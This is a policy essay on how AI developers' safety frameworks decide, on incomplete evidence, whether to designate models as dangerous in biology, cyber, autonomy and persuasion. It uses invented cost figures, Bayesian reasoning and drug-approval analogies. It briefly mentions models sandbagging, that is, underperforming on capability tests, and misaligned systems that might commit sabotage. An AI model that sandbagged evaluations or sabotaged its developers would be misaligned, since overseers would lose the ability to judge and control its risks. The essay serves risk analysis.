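# How the costs of misjudging dangerous AI capabilities differ across biology, cyber, autonomy and persuasion

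## What a danger designation decides and how it can be wrong

The companies that build the most capable AI models test each new model for a short list of abilities that could help someone do harm on a very large scale. They focus mostly on four kinds: helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, acting for long periods without human direction (autonomy, which here includes research to build better AI), and changing what people believe or do (persuasion). A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which of these abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds one. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

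The tests seldom show conclusively whether the model has the dangerous ability, so someone has to decide on incomplete evidence. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether to require the same standard of proof in every domain.

### One decision

Suppose a developer has tested a new model for knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes such tests, which cover five stages from conceiving a weapon to releasing it and include laboratory troubleshooting. The model does very well on troubleshooting but poorly on acquiring materials. The developer wants to release the model next month, and nobody has watched a beginner try to use it in a laboratory.

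OpenAI now has to decide whether to designate the model, which means formally treating it as having a dangerous capability. Designation triggers extra safeguards and has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards against misuse before public release, and stronger security against theft. At the Critical level, the safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI says it plans to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reads the test results. It can recommend designation, recommend no action, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as studies in a working laboratory. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation.

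If the model could guide a beginner all the way to a working weapon and the company does not designate it as dangerous, that is a false negative, or a miss. If the model lacks that ability and the company designates it anyway, that is a false positive, or a false alarm. A miss mainly harms the victims of an attack, most of whom will never have used the product. A false alarm harms legitimate users, in this case the virologists, vaccine developers, clinicians and students whose ordinary questions look like dangerous ones. The developer also loses sales and time. A researcher who gets a refusal knows it at once and can complain, while a miss goes unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

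Restrictions can be severe. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic set its Claude Opus 5.5 model ten multistage cyber challenges, five times each. For a user without special approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. For a user with the approval Anthropic gives to authorised penetration testers, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. The unapproved user loses this capability whether or not the designation is correct, and in a false alarm the loss does not improve safety. Verified access, which means giving a restricted capability only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, reduces the loss but does not remove it, since checking takes time and some honest applicants will not qualify.

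### How dangerous, and how sure

Whether the company designates its model depends on two settings. The capability threshold is how much a model must be able to do before it counts as dangerous. The evidential standard, or the bar, is how sure the company must be that the model has reached that threshold. Speeding fines also depend on two settings, the legal limit and the margin for measurement error that police allow before sending a fine. Changing either one could reduce the number of fines, but the argument for a higher limit depends on how dangerous the road is, while the argument for a wider margin depends on how accurate the camera is.

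Most disputes over designation confuse how dangerous a capability must be with how much evidence is needed that a model has it, because changing either standard changes how many models a company designates. A critic who complains that developers designate too early in biology might mean that helping a beginner with a well-known pathogen is not dangerous enough to matter, or that written tests do not establish that the model can give such help. Evidence about the lethality of known pathogens addresses only the first complaint.

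OpenAI uses the same standard of proof in every domain, test results plus a holistic judgement of all the available evidence, but its High thresholds mark different levels of danger. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives people with basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. This help is usually called uplift, meaning the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using the model. In cyber, a model reaches High when it automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. In AI self-improvement, High means a boost equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. That boost doesn't directly kill anyone, and OpenAI treats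 it as an early marker that requires only security controls. Comparing how readily OpenAI designates models as High in biology and in self-improvement is therefore weak evidence of how much proof it requires.

A company also chooses how much harm counts. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets a much lower floor in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The risks in scope there include a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of losses, from a single incident. Yet both documents describe what a dangerous model can do in biology in almost the same words, so the capability threshold for biology did not fall with the harm floor.

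The wording of a threshold sometimes implicitly sets the standard of proof. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the biological and chemical thresholds concern systems that have a certain ability. The threshold for misaligned systems, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, applies as soon as it is plausible that such a system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Because "plausible" describes the state of the evidence, this threshold requires less proof than the neighbouring ones, which a reader could easily mistake for a lower tolerance of danger. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give much detail on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

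### Shown to be present, or merely not ruled out

Many of the tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. OpenAI says this of some of its own evaluations. For example, a model that cannot answer questions about laboratory troubleshooting will not be able to guide a beginner through laboratory work. Answering them all may still not be enough, because the beginner has to recognise what went wrong, describe it properly and have the manual skill to fix it.

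Some invented numbers make the asymmetry plain. Say the company starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its model has the dangerous capability. A model with the capability passes the test 98% of the time, and a model without it passes half the time. By Bayes' rule,

P(capable | pass) = (0.10 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 18%

P(capable | fail) = (0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.4%

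A fail nearly settles whether the model has the capability, but a pass is only weak evidence. Suppose the probability that a model has the capability is 18%. If the company designates only models it has shown to have the capability, it releases this one without designation. If it designates every model unless it can push the probability below, say, 5%, the same model gets the safeguards on the same evidence. The second rule is precautionary designation. OpenAI says it has done this, treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence that they had. A company can also move from being unable to rule out a capability to believing it is present, as OpenAI did in *Path to Astra*, where a model that earlier "might reach" the Critical level in cyber became one that OpenAI believed had met it.

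In October 2024, Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from its capability thresholds. Such a case is easy to make while models are weak enough to fail easy tests. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out its threshold for automated AI research with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. This difficulty is probably general, because as models improve, they pass the tests that were useful only for ruling out dangerous capabilities. A company that keeps the same rule then ends up designating nearly every model as dangerous until someone builds a harder test.

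A model can also fail a test and still have the dangerous capability. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its own evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A model may also sandbag, which means performing worse under test than it would in real use. If these problems lower a capable model's chance of passing from 98% to 80%, the chance that a model which fails is nonetheless dangerous rises in the example from 0.4% to about 4%.

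### Four properties that separate the domains

Nothing so far gives a reason to treat biology differently from cyber. The reasons people offer come down to four properties.

Severity is how much damage one success does. Reversibility is how far people can undo the harm, or the decision that allowed it, once they discover it. Under OpenAI's rules, the company tracks a capability closely only if the resulting harm is either immediate or beyond feasible remedy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applies the same distinction within a single domain, arguing separately about reversible and irreversible threats from misaligned models. Decisions also vary in reversibility, since a company can quickly lift a mistaken restriction but cannot recall a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system).

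Defensive value is the protection that a capability gives people guarding against the harm it could cause. It excludes other benefits. A model that speeds up cancer research does a lot of good but doesn't protect against a pathogen, so the loss from restricting it counts under the last property, the size and needs of the legitimate user base.

The table below lists the assumptions most discussions start from. The evidence on some of them is weak or suggests the opposite.

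| Domain | Severity of a miss | Reversibility | Defensive value | Legitimate user base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Extreme: possibly millions of deaths from one release | Very low: nobody can call back a spreading pathogen | Low: attackers gain sooner than vaccine makers do | Moderate: researchers, clinicians, students, few of whom need the riskiest details |
| Cyber | Usually money and disruption, with deaths possible if an attack hits critical systems | Mixed: operators can patch and restore, but stolen data stays stolen | High: finding a flaw is the first step to fixing it | Large: security teams, programmers, infrastructure operators |
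| Autonomy | Unclear: from nuisance to loss of human control | High at first, possibly none later if misses compound | Uncertain: the same skills could help people oversee AI | Very large: anyone who hands long tasks to an AI system |
| Persuasion | Diffuse: small per person, hard to trace | Mixed: people change their minds, but an election result stands | Uncertain: persuasion can also correct false beliefs | Very large: everyone who teaches, sells or campaigns |

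Arguments for treating biology and cyber differently rely heavily on the difference in their defensive value. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defensive gains that would offset the danger of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities. For cyber, Help Net Security cites the company's figure of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that partner organisations found in their own systems with Anthropic's Claude Mythos models between April and July 2026. The defensive value depends on how many of these have been fixed, which the figure does not measure.

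### What the current rules cover

Developers list different dangers. The table compares the two OpenAI documents and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which has been in force since July 2026.

| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | "Catastrophic" in its plain sense, with no figure |
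| Biology and chemistry | High: beginners can make known threats. Critical: experts can make dangerous new ones, or the model completes production without people | Tiers 2 and 3 match High and Critical | One threshold for helping people with basic training make weapons of catastrophic potential, one for replacing scarce experts in making novel weapons |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research only | In scope, without separate tiers | No threshold |
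| Cyber | High: automates attacks on reasonably defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened systems, with unknown flaws and no human help | Tiers 2 and 3 close to High and Critical | No threshold |
| Autonomy | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication under research | Loss-of-control tiers, mostly exploratory | Thresholds for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research |
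| Persuasion | Outside the framework | "Harmful manipulation" in scope, approach exploratory | No threshold |

The empty cyber cell in Anthropic's column is odd. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 policy, notes that the company then said cyber operations would "require significant investigation". The July 2026 version still contains no cyber threshold, yet Anthropic runs three tiers of verified access for security work and blocks much of what falls outside them. These restrictions burden security professionals, and the policy gives outsiders no threshold for judging whether the restrictions are a false alarm.

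Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than readers might expect. The policy, as rewritten in February (Anthropic, 2026), separates what the company itself plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

OpenAI's column may become outdated. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company considered its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, a poor fit for the systems it was building. Two weeks later OpenAI was still using the framework's Critical threshold for cyber, and there was no sign of a published replacement by the end of November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), also from November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal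 use and again before public release.

In a policy essay published on 30 November, OpenAI said it now considers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, the most promising basis for capability thresholds shared between developers, alongside other evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The test for passing the first threshold would focus mainly on whether people can still monitor the model. Perplexity is a single number for general ability, so it does not distinguish biology from persuasion, and on its own it cannot show whether a beginner could use the model to grow a pathogen.

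## How the costs of the two errors set the evidence required

How sure a company should be before it designates a model depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued the same about science in general. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone who declares that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should be very sure, while an inspector who passes a batch of belt buckles needs much less confidence because a defective buckle does little harm. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves.

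Scientists can't always avoid value judgements by reporting probabilities and letting somebody else decide what to accept. A developer's testers could report, say, an 18% chance that a model is dangerous, and leave the company's leaders to decide whether 18% is enough. Rudner answered that anyone who reports 18% has accepted the hypothesis that 18% is the right figure. This isn't very convincing, since a tester can report a figure and remain unsure about it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, because practical constraints force them to make value judgements. The same is true of much safety testing. A tester who writes that the company has ruled out a capability must have in mind some probability low enough to count as ruled out, and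 whether that is 5% or 0.1% should depend on how bad a miss would be.

### The break-even probability

A simple version of the decision depends on three quantities. Let F be the cost of the safeguards, including legitimate users' lost work, defenders' lost protection, and the developer's delays and lost sales. Designation incurs F whether or not the model is dangerous. Let B be the harm that the safeguards avert if the model does have the capability. B is smaller than the total harm because some attackers will get around the safeguards or use another tool. Let p be the probability, after all the tests, that the model has the capability.

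| | Capability absent | Capability present |
|---|---|---|
| Designate | F | F |
| Do not designate | 0 | B |

Harm that would happen either way does not affect the choice, so the table omits it. Designating costs F for certain. Not designating has an expected cost of p × B. The company should therefore designate when

pB > F, or equivalently p > F/B.

F/B is the break-even probability, at which the two choices have the same expected cost. Using it as the standard of evidence minimises expected cost.

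Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general form of this rule for computer programs that sort cases into two classes. One of his examples is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate, because paying out on a fraud would cost so much more than annoying a customer. His formula compares each error with the correct decision in the same circumstances. A false alarm costs F more than correctly leaving a harmless model alone. A miss costs L = B − F more than correctly designating a dangerous one, because the company suffers the harm but saves the cost of the safeguards. The threshold is the extra cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two extra costs:

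F / (F + L) = F / (F + B − F) = F/B.

A correct designation still causes losses, so it is a mistake to enter zero for it. Elkan found this mistake in a published data set on German bank loans. Its cost table listed 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for lending to a bad one, and 0 for refusing a bad one. But a refused loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever applied, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. Similarly, a virologist whose question a model refuses loses just as much whether or not the model is dangerous. Leaving out the loss from correct designations gives a bar of F/(F + B), which is too low.

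A company needs to know how many times more the safeguards would save than they cost. It can decide without knowing how many billions a miss would cost, because multiplying all the costs by the same number leaves the decision unchanged. The ratio is still hard to estimate when the harm is deaths and the safeguards take up working hours, because someone has to put both on one scale.

### Four domains with invented figures

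The figures below, in billions of dollars, are invented to show how the rule works. They follow the usual assumptions about severity, defensive value and legitimate users in each domain.

| Domain | F, cost of safeguards | B, harm averted | L, net loss from a miss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.5 | 50 | 49.5 | 1% |
| Cyber | 4 | 10 | 6 | 40% |
| Autonomy | 2 | 40 | 38 | 5% |
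| Persuasion | 6 | 5 | −1 | None |
| Persuasion, with greater harm | 6 | 10 | 4 | 60% |

Suppose that in every domain the tests leave an 18% chance that the model has the dangerous capability. In biology, the expected harm from not designating the model is $9 billion and the safeguards cost $0.5 billion, so the company should designate it. The company should also designate it in autonomy, where the expected harm is $7.2 billion and the safeguards cost $2 billion. In cyber, the expected harm is $1.8 billion and the safeguards cost $4 billion, so the company should not designate the model, even though the evidence is just as strong.

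In the first persuasion row, the safeguards cost more than the harm they avert, so the company should not designate even if it is certain that the model has the capability. Elkan shows that the same choice is always best when the other costs at least as much in every circumstance. Better tests cannot change the decision, but cheaper safeguards or a higher estimate of the harm could. If B is 10, for example, designation becomes worthwhile above 60%. Repeating the mistake in the German loan data, by entering zero as the cost of a correct designation, would set the bar at about 55% in the first persuasion row, where no probability should be high enough, and at about 29% in cyber instead of 40%. It would change almost nothing in biology, because F is tiny compared with B.

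The bars are only as accurate as the estimates of F and B. If the safeguards in biology averted $5 billion of harm instead of $50 billion, the bar would be 10%, and if they averted $500 billion it would be 0.1%. Replacing the invented figures requires records of cyber damage, models of expected harm, and, for autonomy, a judgment about whether one miss makes later ones more costly. People who accept the rule but estimate F and B differently can therefore disagree about whether biology should have a lower bar.

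They may also disagree about whose costs to count. If the developer counts all of F but expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, its own break-even probability in biology is 10%, and it will release models that the public would want it to designate. This is a reason for someone other than the developer to set the threshold, or at least to check the estimates behind it.

### Why a lower bar can need stronger test results

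The break-even probability applies to the company's belief after testing, which depends partly on its belief before. The likelihood ratio measures how much a test result should change that belief. It is the chance that a capable model would produce the result, divided by the chance that an incapable one would. For the earlier test with pass rates of 98% and 50%, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.50 = 1.96.

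Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, where a probability p becomes p/(1 − p). The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. To reach the bar, the tests must therefore supply a ratio of at least

(bar / (1 − bar)) / (prior / (1 − prior)),

where the prior is the probability before testing. Suppose the company starts with a prior of 0.5% in biology and 60% in cyber. These figures are also invented.

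Biology: (0.01 / 0.99) / (0.005 / 0.995) ≈ 2.0

Cyber: (0.40 / 0.60) / (0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.44

In biology, where the bar is 1%, the company needs a result that is twice as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one before it designates the model. A pass on the test above, which has a ratio of 1.96, raises the probability of danger from 0.5% to 0.98%, just short of the bar. In cyber, the probability is already above the 40% bar before testing, so the company should designate the model without further evidence of danger unless the test results cut the odds by more than half.

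The table gives the likelihood ratio the tests must reach for other priors. A figure below 1 means the company should designate the model unless the tests indicate that it lacks the capability.

| Break-even probability | Prior 0.5% | Prior 5% | Prior 20% | Prior 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (biology) | 2.0 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| 5% (autonomy) | 10.5 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.035 |
| 40% (cyber) | 133 | 12.7 | 2.7 | 0.44 |
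| 60% (persuasion, greater harm) | 299 | 28.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

For any given prior, biology still needs the weakest evidence. A company might designate a model in cyber after mediocre results but decline to designate it in biology after better ones. An outsider cannot conclude from this that the company demands more certainty in biology, because it may have started from a lower prior there. Two people with the same threshold can also disagree about a single result if their priors differ. In biology, someone who starts at 0.1% needs a likelihood ratio of about 10 to designate, which no multiple-choice test is likely to supply, while someone who starts at 5% would designate unless the tests cut the odds by a factor of five.

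As models improve, the prior probability of danger rises, and the biology row soon switches from requiring evidence of danger to requiring evidence of safety. This is roughly the position Anthropic described in February, when it found automated research increasingly hard to rule out. Test results also have to be reinterpreted, and Elkan proves a formula for correcting a probability when the proportion of positive cases changes. If a pass meant an 18% chance of danger when 10% of models had the capability, it means about 57% when 40% do. The formula assumes that the dangerous and harmless groups have not themselves changed, but with AI models they usually have. If harmless new models pass 90% of the time instead of 50%, a pass raises the probability of danger only from 40% to 42%.

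### Different error rates for different diseases

Approving a drug is like designating a model, because both impose something that has side effects and is worthwhile only if a hypothesis is true. Trials normally allow at most a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates, for 25 of the most lethal diseases, what this limit would be if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chose it to minimise the expected harm to patients from both kinds of error. The limit was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

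In an earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), Montazerhodjat and Lo used the severity of a disease as the cost, per patient, of rejecting a drug that works. They scored severity from 0 to 1 using American figures on deaths and disability, which gave 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, 0.49 for cirrhosis of the liver and 0.05 for prostate cancer. For the cost of approving a useless drug, they used the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment, 0.07 on the same scale. They assumed an even chance that a drug works, included the cost of giving patients worse treatment during the trial, and chose the trial size and cutoff with the lowest total cost. The resulting chance of approving a useless drug was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, 16.6% for cirrhosis, 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure and 1.2% for prostate cancer.

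These error rates are the share of useless drugs that would pass the trial. They differ from the break-even probability, which is how likely a drug must be to work before approval is worthwhile. The same costs give a break-even probability of 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or about 9%, for pancreatic cancer and 0.07/(0.07 + 0.05), or about 58%, for prostate cancer. Dying patients should therefore accept a drug that probably won't help them, but patients with a mild disease should not. For the same reason, the company in the invented example should designate at 1% in biology but wait for 40% in cyber.

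Montazerhodjat and Lo also complain that medicine took its usual error limits from manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a product matters far less than wrongly rejecting a cure. Rudner draws a similar contrast between drugs and belt buckles. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's equations, the prior and the cost ratio are interchangeable. If the number of people affected stays the same, dividing a drug's odds of working by four changes the appropriate error rate as much as dividing the disease's severity by four.

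The parallel supports the principle of different bars much better than it supports any particular bar for AI. National statistics record how many people die of pancreatic cancer, but nobody has comparable figures for attacks that used an AI model. The assumption that half of candidate drugs work may also stop holding under the policy. If the FDA let through 28% of useless drugs for pancreatic cancer, companies would have a reason to submit weaker candidates, and fewer than half would work. Regulators have so far moved cautiously. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes 2.5% as the near-universal choice in conventional trials. For trials that use Bayesian statistics, it now lists an alternative in which the drug company sets the criterion for success by minimising the expected loss from both errors, and may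 take the seriousness of the disease into account.

### Harm without a clear upper limit

The $50 billion in the biology example is an average over outcomes that range from a failed attack to a pandemic. Such an average has no finite value if the worst outcomes are not rare enough. Suppose a dangerous model creates a 1 in 10 chance of $10 billion of damage, a 1 in 100 chance of $100 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 trillion, and so on. Each step adds $1 billion to the expected harm, so if the steps never end, the total grows without limit. The ratio F/B then falls to zero, and the company should designate every model regardless of the test results.

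These distributions have heavy, or fat, tails. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance alone can produce them. Too few extreme disasters have happened to show how likely they are, so even someone who learns correctly from all the data must still assign considerable probability to terrible outcomes. With ordinary aversion to risk, the expected loss is then unlimited unless the analyst imposes a limit. Weitzman's limit resembles the value economists place on a statistical life, but applies to the survival of civilisation, and he accepted that his results depended heavily on it. He was writing about climate change, but he quotes Richard Posner's remark that bioterrorism is another catastrophe whose probability is often unknown.

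Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a fat tail produces an unlimited loss only if it is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. He also objected that if losing everything were infinitely bad, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it will hit, and no society behaves like that. His other point, which matters more for designation, is that policymakers should consider only the outcomes a policy can change. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect how much anyone spends on deflection.

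B already has this restriction, because it counts only the harm that the safeguards avert. It excludes disasters caused by a state weapons laboratory that doesn't need a chatbot, or by attackers who use another company's model. But this may not remove the problem. If safeguards stop a tenth of attacks of every size, they avert a tenth of the expected loss, and a tenth of an unlimited loss is still unlimited. Extreme outcomes may also affect F. If restrictions slow down vaccine research, they could make a future natural pandemic worse, and an analyst who counts extreme outcomes only in B will set the evidence threshold too low.

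In practice the damage does have a limit, since there are only so many people to kill and so much property to destroy. The bar still depends on how much the last few tenfold increases in damage before that limit add to B. Nordhaus, using the example of building codes for earthquakes, suggests working out the best policy for events that happen once a century, then including rarer and rarer ones to see whether the policy stops changing. Suppose B in biology is $50 billion counting damage up to $1 trillion, and the next two tenfold steps add $10 billion each. The bar then falls from 1% to 0.7%, which hardly matters given how rough the estimates are. If the two steps add $100 billion and $1 trillion instead, the bar falls below 0.05% and depends almost entirely on where the analyst stopped counting.

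### When nobody knows the probability

The rule also needs a value for p, and experts may be unable to agree on one. The company can get around this by comparing regret, meaning how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been. Manski (2022), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, uses the largest possible regret to judge medical decisions that rely on estimated probabilities of illness. Here, the regret is F for designating a harmless model and L for failing to designate a dangerous one. Under the minimax-regret rule, the company makes the choice whose largest regret is smaller, so with no information about p, it should designate whenever F is less than L.

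In the invented example, this rule requires designation in biology, autonomy and cyber, but not in persuasion, even with the greater harm. It gives the same results as assuming a 50% chance that the capability is present. That assumption is strange for a model that has just failed every cyber test, yet the company would still have to designate it. A rule aimed only at avoiding the worst outcome would be cruder still, since it requires designation whenever B exceeds F.

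The method works better when the company can put a range on p. The largest regret from designating is at the bottom of the range, and the largest regret from not designating is at the top. Comparing the two shows that the company should designate when the midpoint of the range is above F/B. If experts put the probability in cyber between 10% and 60%, the midpoint is 35%, which is below F/B for cyber, so the company should not designate. If they put the probability in biology between 0% and 5%, the midpoint is only 2.5%, but that is well above F/B for biology, so the company should designate.

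This gives precautionary designation a numerical threshold. If the bottom of the range is zero, the company should designate unless it can bring the top below twice the break-even probability. That threshold is 2% in biology and 80% in cyber, so a precautionary rule can be sensible in biology and far too strict in cyber. But the answer depends on the ends of the range, which experts find hardest to justify, and a developer could avoid designation by reporting a narrower range than the evidence supports.

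### Decisions that the company can reverse

The analysis so far assumes that the company decides only once, but it can usually decide again when it knows more. In a standard result from conservation economics, Arrow and Fisher (1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) considered land that people cannot restore once they have developed it. If people may later learn how valuable the land is in its natural state, they have an extra reason to leave it alone for now, because only preservation keeps both choices open. Economists call the extra value of keeping both choices open option value, or quasi-option value.

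If the earlier cyber figures cover a year, the safeguards cost $2 billion and avert up to $5 billion in each half. The current estimate is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, and a study will show after six months whether it is. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can add or remove restrictions at any time, so it can decide on each half separately. The bar for designating the model is still 40%. In the first half, the safeguards would cost $2 billion and avert an expected $1.5 billion, so the company should not designate the model for that period.

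Now suppose the company wants to publish the model's weights, which it can never take back. Publishing has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = $3 billion. Keeping the model restricted for six months instead costs $2 billion, plus another $2 billion if the study shows that the model is dangerous, for an expected cost of 2 + 0.3 × 2 = $2.6 billion. Restricting the model is cheaper, even though 30% is below the old bar. The two choices cost the same when 10p = 2 + 2p, so the bar falls from 40% to 25%.

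Irreversibility can also raise the probability of danger needed to justify a designation. If the company can restrict the model whenever it likes, but a regulator will not let it lift a designation once it has made one, designating now costs the full $4 billion. Waiting costs nothing if the model is harmless and $7 billion if it is dangerous ($5 billion of harm in the first half and $2 billion of safeguards in the second). The break-even probability is therefore 4/7, or about 57%. A regulator that makes designations permanent as a precaution gives developers a good reason to delay them.

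Both results depend on the study, because waiting has no option value if nobody is going to learn anything in the next six months. They also depend on the decision being irreversible, which is different from the harm being irreversible. Deaths in a pandemic are permanent, but B already includes them, so reducing the evidence required again because of that permanence would count them twice.

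## The case for a lower bar in biology

People who favour a lower bar in biology usually begin with the consequences of a successful attack. A pathogen spreads by itself beyond the people the attacker reached, nobody can recall it, and releasing it is easier than protecting a population from it. They add that few people have a lawful need for the riskiest knowledge, and that the danger is harder to see in advance than in cyber. If they are right, a developer that waits for proof risks a catastrophe to spare a few users some inconvenience.

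*Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* compares biology with cyber in detail. SecureBio, which builds tests of what AI models can do in biology, wrote it after Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved able to find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids, banks and hospitals. SecureBio thinks this should not have been such a shock, because security experts had warned for years that models were passing the milestones that lead to real attacks. In cyber, a model can find a flaw, write the code to exploit it and run that code, all inside a computer. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to Mythos, so they had time to find and protect their exposed systems.

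To carry out a biological attack, somebody has to obtain materials and equipment and make the procedures work in a laboratory. How dangerous a model is therefore depends on how much it helps a particular person with each step, which is hard to measure. SecureBio expects a spectrum of uplift with no single clear line, so policymakers may be unsure both what should count as dangerous and when a model has reached that point. But the physical work also makes an attack less likely to succeed, since a chatbot cannot grow a virus on its own.

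The developers also put biology first. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons: a virus could spread far beyond its initial target, and cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and common laboratory machines have made the materials easier to get. When Anthropic first switched on its stricter safeguards, in May 2025, the policy covered all CBRN weapons, but the automated filters that block dangerous answers covered only biological weapons. A footnote to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic believed biological weapons "account for the vast majority of the risk". OpenAI tests biological abilities before chemical ones, and uses the results to judge both, because biological threats could be more severe. At its Critical level in biology, OpenAI envisages millions of deaths and few defences for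 society to fall back on.

These are reasons for choosing what to test and protect first, and a company could accept them while demanding the same standard of proof in every domain. OpenAI comes closer to defending a lower bar in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). It admits that its assessments depend on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a weapon, but says that it wants to act early given the stakes, and that waiting to see whether an attack happens is unacceptable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described a similar worry in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He was unsure whether the company could rule out that its model would help "a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", the Oklahoma City bomber, to make a far more destructive weapon.

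*Risky Business*, from the biosecurity organisation NTI, praises OpenAI for classifying its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology without definitive evidence of risk. But NTI recommends precaution for emerging technologies in general, which would support a low bar in cyber too.

### The argument in steps

| Step | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A biological attack could harm far more people than the attacker reaches, because pathogens spread. | Empirical |
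| 2 | Nobody can recall a released pathogen, and defenders respond more slowly than it spreads. | Empirical |
| 3 | Few people have a lawful need for the riskiest knowledge, so restricting it costs little. | Empirical |
| 4 | Developers and governments can see the danger coming less clearly than in cyber. | Empirical |
| 5 | A company should require less evidence when a miss would cost far more than a false alarm. | Value judgement |
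| Conclusion | A company should designate a model in biology on weaker evidence than in cyber. | Follows if the earlier steps hold and the balance of costs in cyber is less lopsided |

Steps 1 and 2 increase B, the harm that safeguards prevent, and step 3 reduces F, the cost of those safeguards. All three steps therefore lower the break-even probability, F/B.

Step 4 does not directly lower the bar. If the tests reveal nothing, the company keeps its starting probability. In the invented example, where the bar in biology was 1% and the prior was 0.5%, a company with useless tests should not designate the model, however hard biology is to measure. But the difficulty of measurement is a reason not to require proof. Proof may never come, because no company can ethically ask volunteers to make and release a weapon to find out whether its model helps.

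Poor visibility may also increase B in biology. A company that underestimates a model's cyber capabilities will probably learn of its mistake from limited attacks, and can restrict the model before worse ones follow. In biology, the first clear evidence could be an epidemic. The mistake would then do much more damage before anyone corrected it, which is a good reason for a lower bar.

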